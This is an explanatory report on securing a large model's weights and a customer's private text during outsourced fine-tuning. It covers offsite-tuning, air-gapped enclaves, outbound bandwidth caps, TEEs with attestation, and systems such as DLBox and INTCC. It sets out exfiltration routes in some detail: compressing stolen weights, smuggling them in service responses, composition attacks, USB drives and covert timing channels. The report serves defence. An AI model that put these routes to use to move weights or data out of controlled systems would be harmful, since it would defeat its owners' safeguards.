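All of these options put the model and the data on machines that one party controls, so none of them works when a hospital is not allowed to send its records anywhere and a developer will not send out its weights. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) proposes a method for this case in which the weight owner sends the data owner a weakened stand-in for the model. The data owner tunes part of the stand-in, and the weight owner puts the tuned part into the real model.

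The method trains only the model's first two and last two layers and keeps the layers in between fixed. The weight owner removes many of the middle layers at regular intervals, which leaves a smaller model that still behaves somewhat like the original. If the owner has enough compute, it then trains the remaining middle layers to imitate the full set. The data owner receives this shortened model, trains the outer layers on its private text and sends only those layers back. It can also train a LoRA adapter inside the outer layers, which in one test cut the number of trained weights from 123 million to 410,000 with no loss of quality.

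The stand-in has to be good enough to steer the training in the right direction, yet poor enough that the data owner won't simply keep it. Xiao and colleagues tested both conditions on eight question-answering benchmarks. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original, untuned | Tuned stand-in | Original with the tuned layers | Original, fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion weights) | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
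| OPT-1.3B | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 48.5 | 35.6 | 53.0 | – |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.0 | 42.0 | 52.1 | – |

For the two smaller models, offsite-tuning came within 0.9 to 1.6 points of full tuning on average. The largest gap on any benchmark was 6.5 points, on questions people asked a search engine. But these stand-ins protected the model poorly. After tuning, they scored higher than the untuned original and within three points of the real model with the tuned layers, so a data owner might well have been content to keep one.

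The two larger models show the opposite pattern. Their stand-ins scored 10 to 17 points worse than the real models, which is what a weight owner would want. Xiao and colleagues lacked the computing power to train these stand-ins to imitate the originals or to fully tune the originals, so the paper doesn't show how much accuracy the method loses on these models. It also doesn't show any single model with both strong protection and a small accuracy loss.

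The paper also leaves open whether someone could rebuild the full model from the stand-in, or the private data from the layers that come back. Rebuilding the model is a concern because a stand-in made only by removing layers consists of the model's real layers. Xiao and colleagues found that about a third of the middle layers was enough, which for a model with 70 billion weights is roughly 47 GB of the owner's weights. Offsite-tuning is therefore worth considering when the data cannot move, but when it can, a training interface gives away less of the model.

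### Splitting or encrypting the computation

In split learning, the data owner and the weight owner each run part of the model and exchange the numbers that pass between the parts. A language model learns by predicting the training text, so a data owner who wants to keep the text private has to run the first layers, which take in the text, and the last layers, whose predictions are compared with it. The weight owner runs the layers in between.

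The traffic is large but manageable. Suppose that each layer of the 70-billion-parameter model passes on 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 KB at 16 bits per number. The 2 GB of text comes to roughly 500 million tokens at four bytes each. With two points of exchange, one pass through the text would send about

2 × 500 million × 16 KB ≈ 16 TB

in each direction, which takes about a day and a half at one gigabit per second. Confidentiality is the harder problem. The data owner holds a few of the real layers, and the weight owner receives numbers calculated from the private text, from which it may be able to work out some of the words.

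Encrypted computation lets a host calculate with data it cannot read, so in principle the host could tune a model without reading any of the text. However, encryption replaces each simple multiplication with far more work. The overhead of a related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, gives some idea of the scale. These proofs let a provider show that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the weights, although they don't hide the client's data from the provider. Jin and colleagues cite systems whose overhead is thousands of times the ordinary computation, and one that took up to 15 extra minutes to produce a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model. Tuning is more demanding than producing text, so cryptographic methods are an unlikely choice for a 70-billion-parameter model today.

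### What a model's outputs give away

Someone who can query a model through an interface but can't see its weights can still collect enough answers to imitate it by distillation. In 2025 OpenAI alleged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have done this through large-scale automated querying of OpenAI's models. According to Hurel and colleagues, the allegation concerned misuse of OpenAI's ordinary interface, not a break-in. Researchers have also recovered part of a commercial language model, which suggests that an interface can reveal a little about the weights themselves.

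An imitation trained on a model's answers is less valuable than a stolen copy of the weights. Whoever makes it needs their own model to train, and the result is likely to be weakest on subjects that the collected answers don't cover. It can still be valuable if the original has a rare skill. Log-probabilities make imitation easier because they show how much probability the model gave its answer, so the owner should return them only for work that needs them.

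Limiting the number of answers the engineers can collect has limited value because ordinary testing produces so many. If they carry out 200 tuning runs and test each on 1,000 questions with answers of 500 tokens, they collect 100 million tokens, or about 400 MB of text. A limit low enough to prevent imitation of the model could stop the project. The owner can instead grade the answers on its own machines and show the engineers only the scores and 50 answers from each run, which reduces the text they see to 5 million tokens, or about 20 MB. Since the test questions change little from run to run, a sudden variety of new questions is a better warning sign than volume alone.

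The risk of letting the outside engineers query the model depends on who can already use it. If the owner sells access, someone who wants to copy the model can collect its answers as a paying customer, so the engineers add little risk. If the model is unreleased, the engineers may be the only outsiders who can imitate it or tell a competitor how good it is.

### Access for the 12 engineers

Training the adapter in the running example doesn't require a full copy of the weights outside the owner's machines. Most of the engineers don't need access to the weights, because adapter training works well through an interface.

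The owner could divide the work like this:

| What the work requires | Access to give | Who gets it | What they could still take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model on outside machines | Full copy | Nobody | – |
| Inspecting activations, changing model code, tracing faults on the server | Work inside the owner's environment | Up to three engineers, only while a particular problem requires it | The whole model, if they can get it out |
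| Testing new loss functions and training methods | Training interface, with adapter downloads switched off | Five engineers | Sampled answers, training know-how and any text they can open |
| Trying standard settings on a finished dataset | Managed jobs | Nobody, since the interface also covers this | – |
| Cleaning text, writing examples, designing tests | Data and evaluations only | Four engineers | The text they work on, and knowledge of the tests |

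The other three engineers can start with the same interface as the five. If the owner's employees can handle the faults that require direct access, the three may never need more access, and no outside engineer will be able to open the weight file. The extra work for employees is probably worth it for a model much more capable than any public one.

The engineers' programs and the customer's text should stay on the owner's second group of machines, and the laptops should receive only a picture of the screen. An engineer could still photograph the screen. At 500 words per screen, capturing all 2 GB would take more than 600,000 photographs, but a few dozen could expose individual customers. The owner can reduce that risk by letting the five training engineers use the text in their runs without opening it, and by giving each of the four data engineers only a share of the records. The training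 engineers would then have to ask a colleague to check the text whenever they suspected that a bad example had spoiled a run.

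## Building an air-gapped enclave and limiting what leaves it

The engineers who use the training interface have no accounts on the machines that hold the weights, but an intruder who exploits a flaw in those machines' software doesn't need an account. The owner therefore also has to use the network to limit where files can go after someone gets hold of them. An air gap does this by removing every network connection between the enclave and the outside world. If a connection has to stay open, an outbound cap limits how much data per second can leave through it.

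### The Weight Enclave

The most detailed public design is the Weight Enclave, part of the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chip features. These measures are meant to ensure that, by 2028 or 2029, AI developers could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo concludes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading AI model and defend it against the most capable states. The design is therefore still largely a plan.

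The plan places one network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several buildings if two encryption devices from different manufacturers protect each link, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Every site, including remote offices, has to meet the same physical rules, so an outside engineer would have to travel to an approved room rather than log in from home.

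The weights stay in inner networks called Weight Enclaves, along with every machine that needs to read them for training, fine-tuning or answering questions. Each enclave occupies a single facility and may not be networked to another enclave. Each has a narrow, capped connection to the outer network for incoming requests and outgoing results, although Thiergart and colleagues describe the enclaves as air-gapped. The true air gap is around the outer network, so a thief working over the network would have to get the weights through the capped connection and then across that gap.

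Enclave machines run only programs on an approved list, each tested and cryptographically signed. Interactive coding is banned, so engineers cannot experiment by typing commands on these machines. A reviewer therefore sees every training program before it can access the weights. People can still try out unreviewed code on confined machines in the outer network.

Reviewing each program separately can miss what Thiergart and colleagues call "composition attacks", in which a compromised machine runs a series of approved operations that are harmless individually but together send out secret data. They find that current AI chips lack a mechanism to prevent this. They suggest having the chip check that operations run in an approved order, or combining operations into larger blocks that reviewers can verify as a whole.

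All data from outside first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software looks for poisoned training examples and other content meant to manipulate a model. People then review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best detectors are inadequate against skilled attackers. Screening can also weaken confidentiality because reviewers may have to read a customer's text, so the data owner should add them to the list of people with access to it.

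The building rules draw on those for rooms where US officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through two interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Shielded racks inside the enclave weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, because a state agency might be able to reconstruct secrets from those emissions. Only people with the highest level of vetting may enter unescorted, and only in pairs.

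### A lighter design in Switzerland

*Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a much lighter kind of enclave, the "trusted computing environment", which the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre is developing for institutions with sensitive data, such as hospitals. Each institution gets its own cluster within the centre's Alps supercomputer. The cluster has a separate virtual network that runs on physical equipment shared with other customers, and access rules block traffic between that network and everyone else's. The institution encrypts its storage with keys that only it holds, and it installs and runs all the software itself.

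The Weight Enclave protects an owner's model against spies and the owner's own staff, whereas the Swiss environments mainly protect an institution's data against the host and its other customers. The Swiss environments would do little to stop a dishonest researcher inside the hospital, or an outside engineer whom the hospital had let in. Conciatore and colleagues mention no cap on outbound data. They call the environments air-gapped, but encrypted traffic passes in and out. The encryption prevents the host from reading the data in transit, and also from noticing stolen files in it.

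The virtual network depends on correct settings, so one mistake by an administrator could undo the separation. The encryption doesn't protect data while the processor is working on it, as is also the case on an ordinary host's machines. The centre was also waiting for the outside assessment and certification it needs before using the environments for sensitive production work. The advantage is that nobody has to construct a building. Russo (2026) reports that engineers plan a similar environment on Alps for Lausanne University Hospital, with a separate virtual cluster for data mining and machine learning.

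### How an outbound cap works

An outbound cap makes use of the size of the weights. The time a file needs to leave is

time = bits ÷ rate

Thiergart and colleagues don't set a rate and list it among their open questions. Suppose that the owner of the 70-billion-parameter model chooses 10 kbit/s, or 10,000 bits per second, roughly the speed of a telephone modem around 1990. The 140 GB file contains 1.12 trillion bits, so it would take 112 million seconds, or about 3.6 years, to leave. These are the times for each file at three rates:

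| File | Size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 kbit/s | At 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 16 bits per weight | 140 GB | 13 days | 3.6 years | 36 years |
| Model, 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | 3.2 days | 324 days | 8.9 years |
| Training text | 2 GB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| Adapter | 320 MB | 43 minutes | 3 days | 30 days |

The cap limits a theft even if nobody notices it. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot have taken more than 10 GB, whatever the method. At 10 kbit/s, about 9 GB could leave during the 84-day job, a quarter of the four-bit model. A thief who used the whole allowance would also crowd out the engineers' results, and the engineers would probably complain that the results were missing.

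The limit has to be in hardware, because an alarm can be too slow. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured traffic between two AI machines to check whether somebody was secretly training a model. Their monitoring software took a reading every 15 seconds, but the link could carry 100 gigabits per second, so the 35 GB model could leave in under three seconds, between one reading and the next.

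The owner also has to count every copy of the model and every outbound connection. If four enclaves hold the same model and each has its own 10 kbit/s connection, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a quarter of the model from each, extracting the four-bit version in 81 days instead of 324. The theft may also continue past day 84, since malicious software left in the enclave could keep sending data after the engineers leave.

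The table also shows that the cap does little to protect the adapter or the training text. At 10 kbit/s, both could leave several times over during the job. A fragment of a model is worth far less than the whole, but a thief doesn't need all of the text, so a slower cap protects it less than the table suggests. A customer record of 2,000 characters takes less than two seconds to send at 10 kbit/s and 16 seconds at 1 kbit/s. Text also compresses well, which shortens all the times for the dataset.

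Thiergart and colleagues recognise this limit. Their cap depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where it isn't. The owner can protect the adapter by running the tuned model inside the enclave, so that nobody has a legitimate reason to send the adapter out and the boundary can reject any attempt to do so. To protect the text, the owner has to rely on the access plan's limits on who can read what.

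### How slow the connection can be

A tuning job needs little outbound data if most of the work stays inside the enclave. The sample of test answers that the 12 engineers see under the access plan totals about 20 MB, which averages 22 bits per second over 84 days. Even the full 400 MB of answers would average only 441 bits per second. A cap of 1 kbit/s would be enough on average, but the engineers would wait 13 minutes for the 50 answers from one run, compared with 80 seconds at 10 kbit/s.

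Some kinds of work would need to change. An engineer who writes a new loss function on an outside machine needs the model's log-probability for every token. At four bytes each, the log-probabilities for one pass through the 500 million tokens of training text would total 2 GB and take 18.5 days to send out at 10 kbit/s. The loss function would therefore have to run inside the enclave, as reviewed and signed code. Activations are even larger, at 16 KB for one layer's output on a single token, which would take 13 seconds to send. Engineers who want to study them would have to send in an analysis program and get back a summary.

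Thiergart and colleagues suggest similar ways to save capacity, such as combining results before they leave and removing the intermediate reasoning that some models write before an answer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the text that leaves, since text is much easier to compress than weights. It also suggests having the most capable model only answer short questions from a weaker one, which writes the full response outside the enclave. That might suit a service with many users, but it would be a poor way to test a tuned model because engineers need to see its actual output.

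### How far a thief could shrink the weights

The times in the table assume that four bits per weight is as small as the model gets. That is reasonable for someone who wants to run the compressed file, but a thief can afford to spend time repairing the model afterwards. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much difference this makes. They compressed two small public models far more than usual, restored them to normal size and then trained them briefly to recover some of the lost ability. They tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column shows how long the 70-billion-parameter model would take to leave at 10 kbit/s if it shrank by the same ratio:

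| Model | Bits per weight | Score after recovery | Original score | Time for the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 | 56.5 | 164 days |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 | 56.5 | 93 days |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 | 56.5 | 47 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 | 70.5 | 244 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 | 70.5 | 183 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 48.5 | 70.5 | 123 days |

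The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its original size. The recovery training used a billion tokens, around 0.01% of what the model's developer had used. Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, and it scored no better than guessing, so the ability must have survived in the compressed file.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points when compressed to about a tenth of its size, but it received only 50 million tokens of recovery training, a twentieth as much as the smaller model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Neither model has close to 70 billion weights. Brown and colleagues also compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, 1/160 of the normal size, and the restored weights were still close to the originals. They lacked the resources to test whether the model still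 worked. If it did, an attacker could send a model of that size out of the enclave in eight days at 10 kbit/s, or 81 days at 1 kbit/s.

A cautious owner should therefore plan for about one bit per weight and treat 0.1 bits as an unproven possibility. At one bit per weight, the model is 8.75 GB, which could just about be sent out at 10 kbit/s during the 84-day job. At 1 kbit/s it would take more than two years, and a better model might well be free to download by then.

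Compression also helps a thief who can hide stolen weights in a lot of legitimate traffic. Brown and colleagues modelled an intruder who has already taken over the servers of a public AI service and smuggles out a 1.8-trillion-parameter model in ordinary responses. Under their assumptions for a text-only service, stealing the full-size model takes 6,000 days, and stealing a version compressed 32-fold takes 188. They assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which gives the thief a 0.2% chance of getting the full-size model out and an 83% chance with the compressed one. The detection rate is a guess, and they did not account for the possibility that faster theft is easier to notice. They also excluded anyone who could plug in a USB drive.

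They tested three defences that act on the weights themselves. Extra training made a model 3 to 10% harder to compress, which is too little to matter much. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together, failed because an attacker could undo much of the rearrangement. Hiding an identifying mark in the weights worked better and took a tenth of a second for the one layer they marked. The mark survived a short round of further tuning, though they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. An owner could give each enclave's copy a different mark to find out later which one had leaked, but this wouldn't help recover the leaked copy.

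### What Anthropic has built

Anthropic has given the clearest public account of a developer using an outbound cap. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. It expected to lower the limits over time, until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. Setting the limits already helped staff detect unusual traffic, because they had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems.

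Anthropic's longer report on the same safeguards describes the cap but doesn't give a rate, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for Claude. The safeguards are also not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. An outside engineer with that access would be one of these insiders. The report calls the cap a step towards air-gapped networks, which might eventually become necessary.

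Since then Anthropic has investigated how much isolated networks would reduce productivity. According to its *Previous goals*, it planned to measure this by simulating such networks at a very small scale, with a few limited remote connections. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows that in May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure how much they slowed people down. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

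Anthropic went from doubting isolation to testing it within five months, which suggests it is more practical than it first appeared. But the roadmap gives no productivity figures, and the prototypes mostly left out the physical security that makes the Weight Enclave so expensive. Running a finished model in isolation is also easier than doing research that way, because the programs change less often.

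### Removable drives and other ways across an air gap

Attackers have crossed air gaps many times, mostly using removable drives. *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), by the Slovak security company ESET, reviewed 17 publicly known sets of malicious tools for attacking air-gapped networks and found that all of them relied on USB drives. It found no confirmed use of the more exotic methods researchers have demonstrated, such as sending data by sound or radio waves. Stuxnet, the best-known attack on an air-gapped network, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. In 2024 ESET reported that a spying group called GoldenJackal had targeted a European government organisation with tools for reaching air-gapped computers.

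These are only the attacks that someone discovered, and security companies can see little of what happens on networks with no outside connection. Still, the known attacks suggest that most owners should control drives before they pay for shielded racks. Nevo lists digital access to air-gapped networks and planting portable devices among the ways to attack an AI developer.

Drives matter all the more because an outbound cap has no effect on them. A pocket-sized memory stick can hold the full 140 GB model, and copying it takes minutes. Yet the Weight Enclave depends on physical media for anything too large for the capped connection. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption and physical safeguards for these transfers. Encryption protects the data if a drive is lost or stolen on the way, but not if the courier also has the key, so different people should carry the drive and the key.

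The owner of the 70-billion-parameter model can avoid most of this risk because nothing large needs to leave the enclave. The 2 GB of training text fits on one write-once DVD, which can carry files in but cannot carry anything new out. Software updates can arrive the same way. The enclave's machines then need read-only disc drives and USB ports that are disabled for storage. Staff can destroy the discs on site after use.

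A disc can still bring in malicious software. Blocking unsigned code and scanning the disc on a separate computer first provide some protection, but a flaw in the program that reads a file might let an attacker take control without running an unsigned program. Even then, the outbound cap would limit what the attacker could send back.

### The price in lost work

The ban on interactive coding is probably the most expensive rule for a tuning project. Engineers commonly find a bug by changing a line, running the program and looking at the result, several times an hour. In an enclave, each new version has to go through testing and signing. Suppose the eight engineers who use the training interface each submit two programs a week for 12 weeks, and a reviewer spends two hours on each program. The 192 reviews would take one of the owner's employees 384 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work,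 in addition to the engineers' waiting time.

The owner can cut that figure by reviewing one flexible training program at the start. Engineers can then change its settings, such as the learning rate or the choice of examples, without submitting new code. They can also find many bugs outside the enclave by testing with a small public model and invented text. Only programs that do something new with the real model need another review.

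The limit of one facility per enclave is a bigger obstacle for developers who train very large models across several sites. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between two machines, around two million times what a 10 kbit/s connection can carry. A method that exchanges updates less often reduced the total from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, which would still take two and a half years to send at 10 kbit/s. Thiergart and colleagues say developers might carry updates between sites on drives each day, but they call the problem an open question. The limit doesn't affect the adapter job, which one facility can handle.

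Nevo argues that a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't, and proposes that the US government help develop the necessary tools in advance, so that companies could adopt them quickly if models became dangerous enough. He expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. An ordinary tuning client cannot pay for that, but it can copy the cheaper parts of the design that don't require a new building, such as a separate network, a slow connection and a ban on USB drives.

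### An enclave for the 12 engineers

For an owner planning for SL3, a reasonable arrangement has three zones:

| Zone | What it holds | Who works there | What can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight machines | The model, checkpoints, adapter and signed training program | No outside engineer | Results, at 1 kbit/s |
| Second group of machines | The engineers' programs and the customer's text | All 12 engineers, each with limited access to the text | A picture of the screen |
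| Laptops | No project files | The same 12 engineers | Whatever a person can read, remember or photograph |

The laptops should connect only to the second group of machines, which never holds the weights. A video stream of a screen can use 5 Mbit/s, enough to carry the four-bit model in less than 16 hours if someone found a way to hide it in the video. With this arrangement, a stolen model would have to pass through the 1 kbit/s connection before it reached a laptop, so the faster screen link would not speed up the theft.

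Under this arrangement, the three engineers who might have needed to work directly on the model can instead write a diagnostic program and send it in for signing, and an employee can handle anything that requires live access. Some faults will take days to fix instead of hours. If the project cannot tolerate that delay, the owner has to let an engineer work directly on the model for a while and rely on supervision to protect the weights.

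The customer's text is less secure than the weights because it is one step from the laptops and even a few stolen records can do harm. If that risk is too high, the owner can disconnect the second group of machines from the laptops and have the engineers work on site. This air-gaps the text and brings the arrangement closer to the SL5 design. The owner would have to pay for 12 people to travel or relocate for 84 days, and would need to keep phones and drives out of the room.

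## Fine-tuning on hardware that its operator cannot read

An outbound cap limits what can leave an enclave, but the people who administer its machines can still read the files inside. Disk encryption doesn't stop them, because they can read the decrypted data in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that blocks their access to this memory. It is most useful when the weight owner and the data owner both send their files to a third-party host. It could also keep a weight owner's own administrators from reading a customer's text.

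### How a TEE works

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. So can the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server among several customers. Anyone who controls either can copy the weights out of a running job. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor blocks attempts to read the protected memory from outside, including those from the operating system.

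Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026). TDX and SEV-SNP suit fine-tuning better because ordinary training software can run in the virtual machine with few changes.

Even when other software is blocked, somebody could tap the connection between the processor and the server's main memory, which is on separate modules. The processor therefore encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it when it comes back, using a key that the host never receives. The data is readable inside the chip, so the processor can calculate with it at close to normal speed, which makes a TEE much faster than encrypted computation.

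The owners also need to know what is running inside. When a TEE starts, the hardware measures the software it loads by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. Attestation lets someone elsewhere check that measurement. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the proof as

σ = Sign(sk, Hash(code), nonce)

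where sk is a secret signing key that the hardware protects and the nonce is a random number that the person checking has just chosen. That person confirms the signature with a matching public key, which the chip maker vouches for, and compares the hash with that of the program they expected. The nonce prevents the host from reusing an old report that it saved while the right program was running.

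A GPU, the chip that does most of the computation in training, is separate from the main processor (the CPU) and has its own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a common arrangement with one TEE on each chip. The CPU decrypts the files inside its TEE, then re-encrypts them and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them into memory that the host cannot read.

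### Who gets the keys, and when

The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers models that answer questions and leaves fine-tuning out of its scope, but the same way of releasing keys works for a tuning job. Suppose that the owner of the 70-billion-parameter model and its customer rent machines from a host that neither wants to trust:

1. The two owners agree on a training program. Each reads the source code, builds the program and notes its hash.
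2. The weight owner encrypts the 140 GB model and the data owner encrypts the 2 GB of text, each with its own key. They send the encrypted files to the host and keep the keys.
3. The host starts the program in a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The program creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, and a private key that never leaves the TEE.
4. Each owner sends a nonce. The CPU returns a signed report containing the hash, the nonce and the program's public key, and the GPU returns a report of its own.
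5. Each owner checks the signatures, the hash and whether the chips have the latest security updates.
6. If everything matches, each owner encrypts its file key with the program's public key and sends it. The host passes on these messages but cannot open them.
7. The program decrypts the files, trains the adapter and encrypts it for whichever owner the contract names.

The program needs both keys, so neither owner can substitute a different program without the other noticing. If the program encrypts its checkpoints with a key that exists only in the TEE, a crash destroys the key and makes the checkpoints unreadable. The owners can instead hold a checkpoint key and release it to a restarted program after the same checks.

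In practice, a key server would check the program before releasing the keys, so that nobody has to approve each restart. The owners of the weights and data should run that server themselves or have someone other than the host run it. Otherwise, the host's administrators might be able to change the rule about which program receives the keys.

### What the approved program can give away

This sequence prevents the host's administrators, other customers on the same server and anyone who breaks into the host's operating system from reading the weights and training data. It does not restrict the approved program, which can read everything, so the people who write that program become the main risk.

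If one of the 12 outside engineers adds a few lines that copy customer records into the training log, and both owners approve the program without noticing them, the TEE will run those lines like any others. Attestation will confirm that nobody has altered the program, but it doesn't show that the program is safe.

Accidental flaws can have the same effect. The hash describes the program as it was at start-up, so if a badly formed training file later triggers a bug that lets an attacker take control, a new report can still show the approved hash. A short program with few features is easier to review and gives an attacker less to exploit.

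A program's output can reveal secrets even if the program has no flaws. Duddu and He point out that a model running in a TEE can still reveal sensitive inputs in its answers. A malicious program could leak much more. In *DLBOX*, Hur, Kim and colleagues (2025) consider a healthcare start-up that trains a model on a hospital's records and then receives the finished model. The start-up's developers could write the records directly into the weights. The adapter in the running example has room for 320 MB, roughly five to eight times what it could store through ordinary training. The adapter's owner would see only 160 million numbers and would have trouble telling that some of them were copied text.

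The owners can avoid much of this risk by having their own employees write the training code and letting the outside engineers choose only the settings. But some projects hire outside engineers because they can write better training code, and two research designs address that case.

### Letting developers train on data they cannot take

Hur and colleagues built DLBox, a system that controls what the developers get back. Developers can train a model on the data owner's records, but they receive it only if it was properly trained, without records written into its weights. DLBox runs on PyTorch, a widely used training library, inside AMD's SEV-SNP. It stopped known attacks in the researchers' tests, but the researchers consider complete protection infeasible. Even a properly trained model can carry traces of its data.

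DLBox is meant for training runs, but when a run goes wrong, engineers also need to stop the job, inspect a strange example, change a line of code and try again. This is hard to combine with attestation because the hash doesn't cover commands typed after start-up. Operators of TEEs therefore often disable remote commands and debugging tools.

Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, propose a way for outside engineers to fine-tune a model on data they cannot read. They treat the engineers as potential thieves and divide the TEE into two parts. The engineers write ordinary Python code in the controller, which attestation doesn't cover. The data and the model stay in the runtime, whose program the data owner has checked through attestation. If an engineer asks for the first customer record, the controller receives a random reference number instead of the text. The engineer can use that number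 in later commands, for example to train on the record, but cannot read anything from it.

The runtime gives every item one of five sensitivity labels. Anything calculated from several items inherits the highest label among them, and only items with the lowest label can leave in readable form. A few functions that the data owner has approved in advance can lower a label, for example by replacing names in a text or adding random noise to a statistic. In one test, the engineers needed to know how long the training examples were to set a maximum length. With noise added, INTCC reported that 90% of examples were no longer than 1,556 tokens, when the true figure was 1,539. An engineer would choose a limit of 2,048 with either number.

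Bing and colleagues tested INTCC on a server with one Nvidia H100. With 1,000 examples, fine-tuning models of about 7 billion weights took roughly 4.5% longer than in an ordinary TEE. With 10,000 examples, models of 7 to 8 billion weights took less than 1% longer, because much of the extra work happens once per job. These figures don't include the time that the TEE itself adds.

INTCC blocked every simulated attempt to print sensitive data, save it to a file or send it over the network, but its designers chose those attacks. The system doesn't defend against covert channels, such as a program that signals one letter at a time by varying how long its operations take. The tool for removing names and other identifying details found 95.6% of them. At that rate, if the engineers previewed text containing 10,000 such details, about 440 would still be visible.

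INTCC also protects the outside firm's know-how, which a firm working for several competing clients may value as much as the clients value their data. At the end of a job, INTCC produces a zero-knowledge proof that the engineers' commands followed the labelling rules, without revealing the commands. Producing the proof took about nine seconds in the tuning test.

For the 12 engineers, INTCC would work much like the training interface in their access plan, with labels controlling what comes back and a TEE preventing the host from reading what it processes. The owners would still have to decide what test clears the adapter for release. The adapter is derived from the customer's text, so the labelling rule gives it the highest label, and it cannot leave until that test is defined and the adapter passes it.

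### What current GPUs support, and the cost in training time

Nvidia's H100 supports TEEs, as do several chips of the newer Blackwell generation, including the B200, B300 and RTX Pro 6000. Microsoft already rents out protected virtual machines with such GPUs in its cloud.

The protection barely slows the calculations. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication, the bulk of the work in training, ran within 0.2% of its normal speed on a protected B300. The delays come from moving data between chips, because everything that leaves a protected chip must be encrypted. In the same tests, software that answers users' questions lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. A faster GPU finishes its calculations sooner, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting for the encrypted link to the CPU.

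Slowdowns measured while a model answers questions are a poor guide to training, because GPUs that train together exchange far more data. In the most common method, each GPU works on different examples, then they all combine their gradients. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much encrypting this exchange slows training. With four GPUs, each training step took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the older GPT-2 family.

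Most of that delay came from the number of messages. Training software normally sends gradients in many small pieces so that the GPUs can exchange some while still calculating others. With encryption, each piece takes extra time to encrypt, decrypt and check. Lee and colleagues changed one setting to send fewer, larger pieces, which cut the training time for GPT-2 XL to about three times the normal duration, still too slow for most projects.

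The newest results are much better. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained two models, with 41 billion and about 43 billion weights, on a server with eight B200s. The protection slowed training by 10 to 13%, all due to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Answering questions was about 1 to 3% slower with well-configured software and 30 to 40% slower with some standard configurations.

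The two studies used different models, software and ways of dividing the work, so the improvement isn't all due to the chips. Asad and Grunseid also work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. But they compared each job with and without protection on the same machine, so a 10 to 13% slowdown is a reasonable planning figure for one modern server. A 24-hour run would take about three hours longer. They didn't measure jobs spread over several servers, where they expect efficient protection to be harder.

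Adapter training should be affected less than this. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the 140 GB model fits on a single GPU, with some room for the adapter and the working data. Several GPUs could each hold a full copy and exchange only the adapter's gradients, about 320 MB per step instead of the 140 GB that tuning every weight would require. This estimate is based on file sizes, so the owner should time a short run before relying on it.

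The protection also removes tools that engineers use to speed up training. Nvidia disables detailed timing and profiling in this mode because they could reveal what the GPU is processing. Engineers can look for slow code on an unprotected machine with no confidential files, as they do when looking for bugs.

### Checking a run that took place outside a TEE

A provider may decline to tune a model inside a TEE because its machines don't support TEEs or the job is spread over too many machines. The customer can then use AFTune, the spot-checking system by Jin and colleagues, to verify that the provider did the job as agreed. AFTune doesn't keep the data confidential, because the provider still trains on ordinary GPUs and can read the data throughout.

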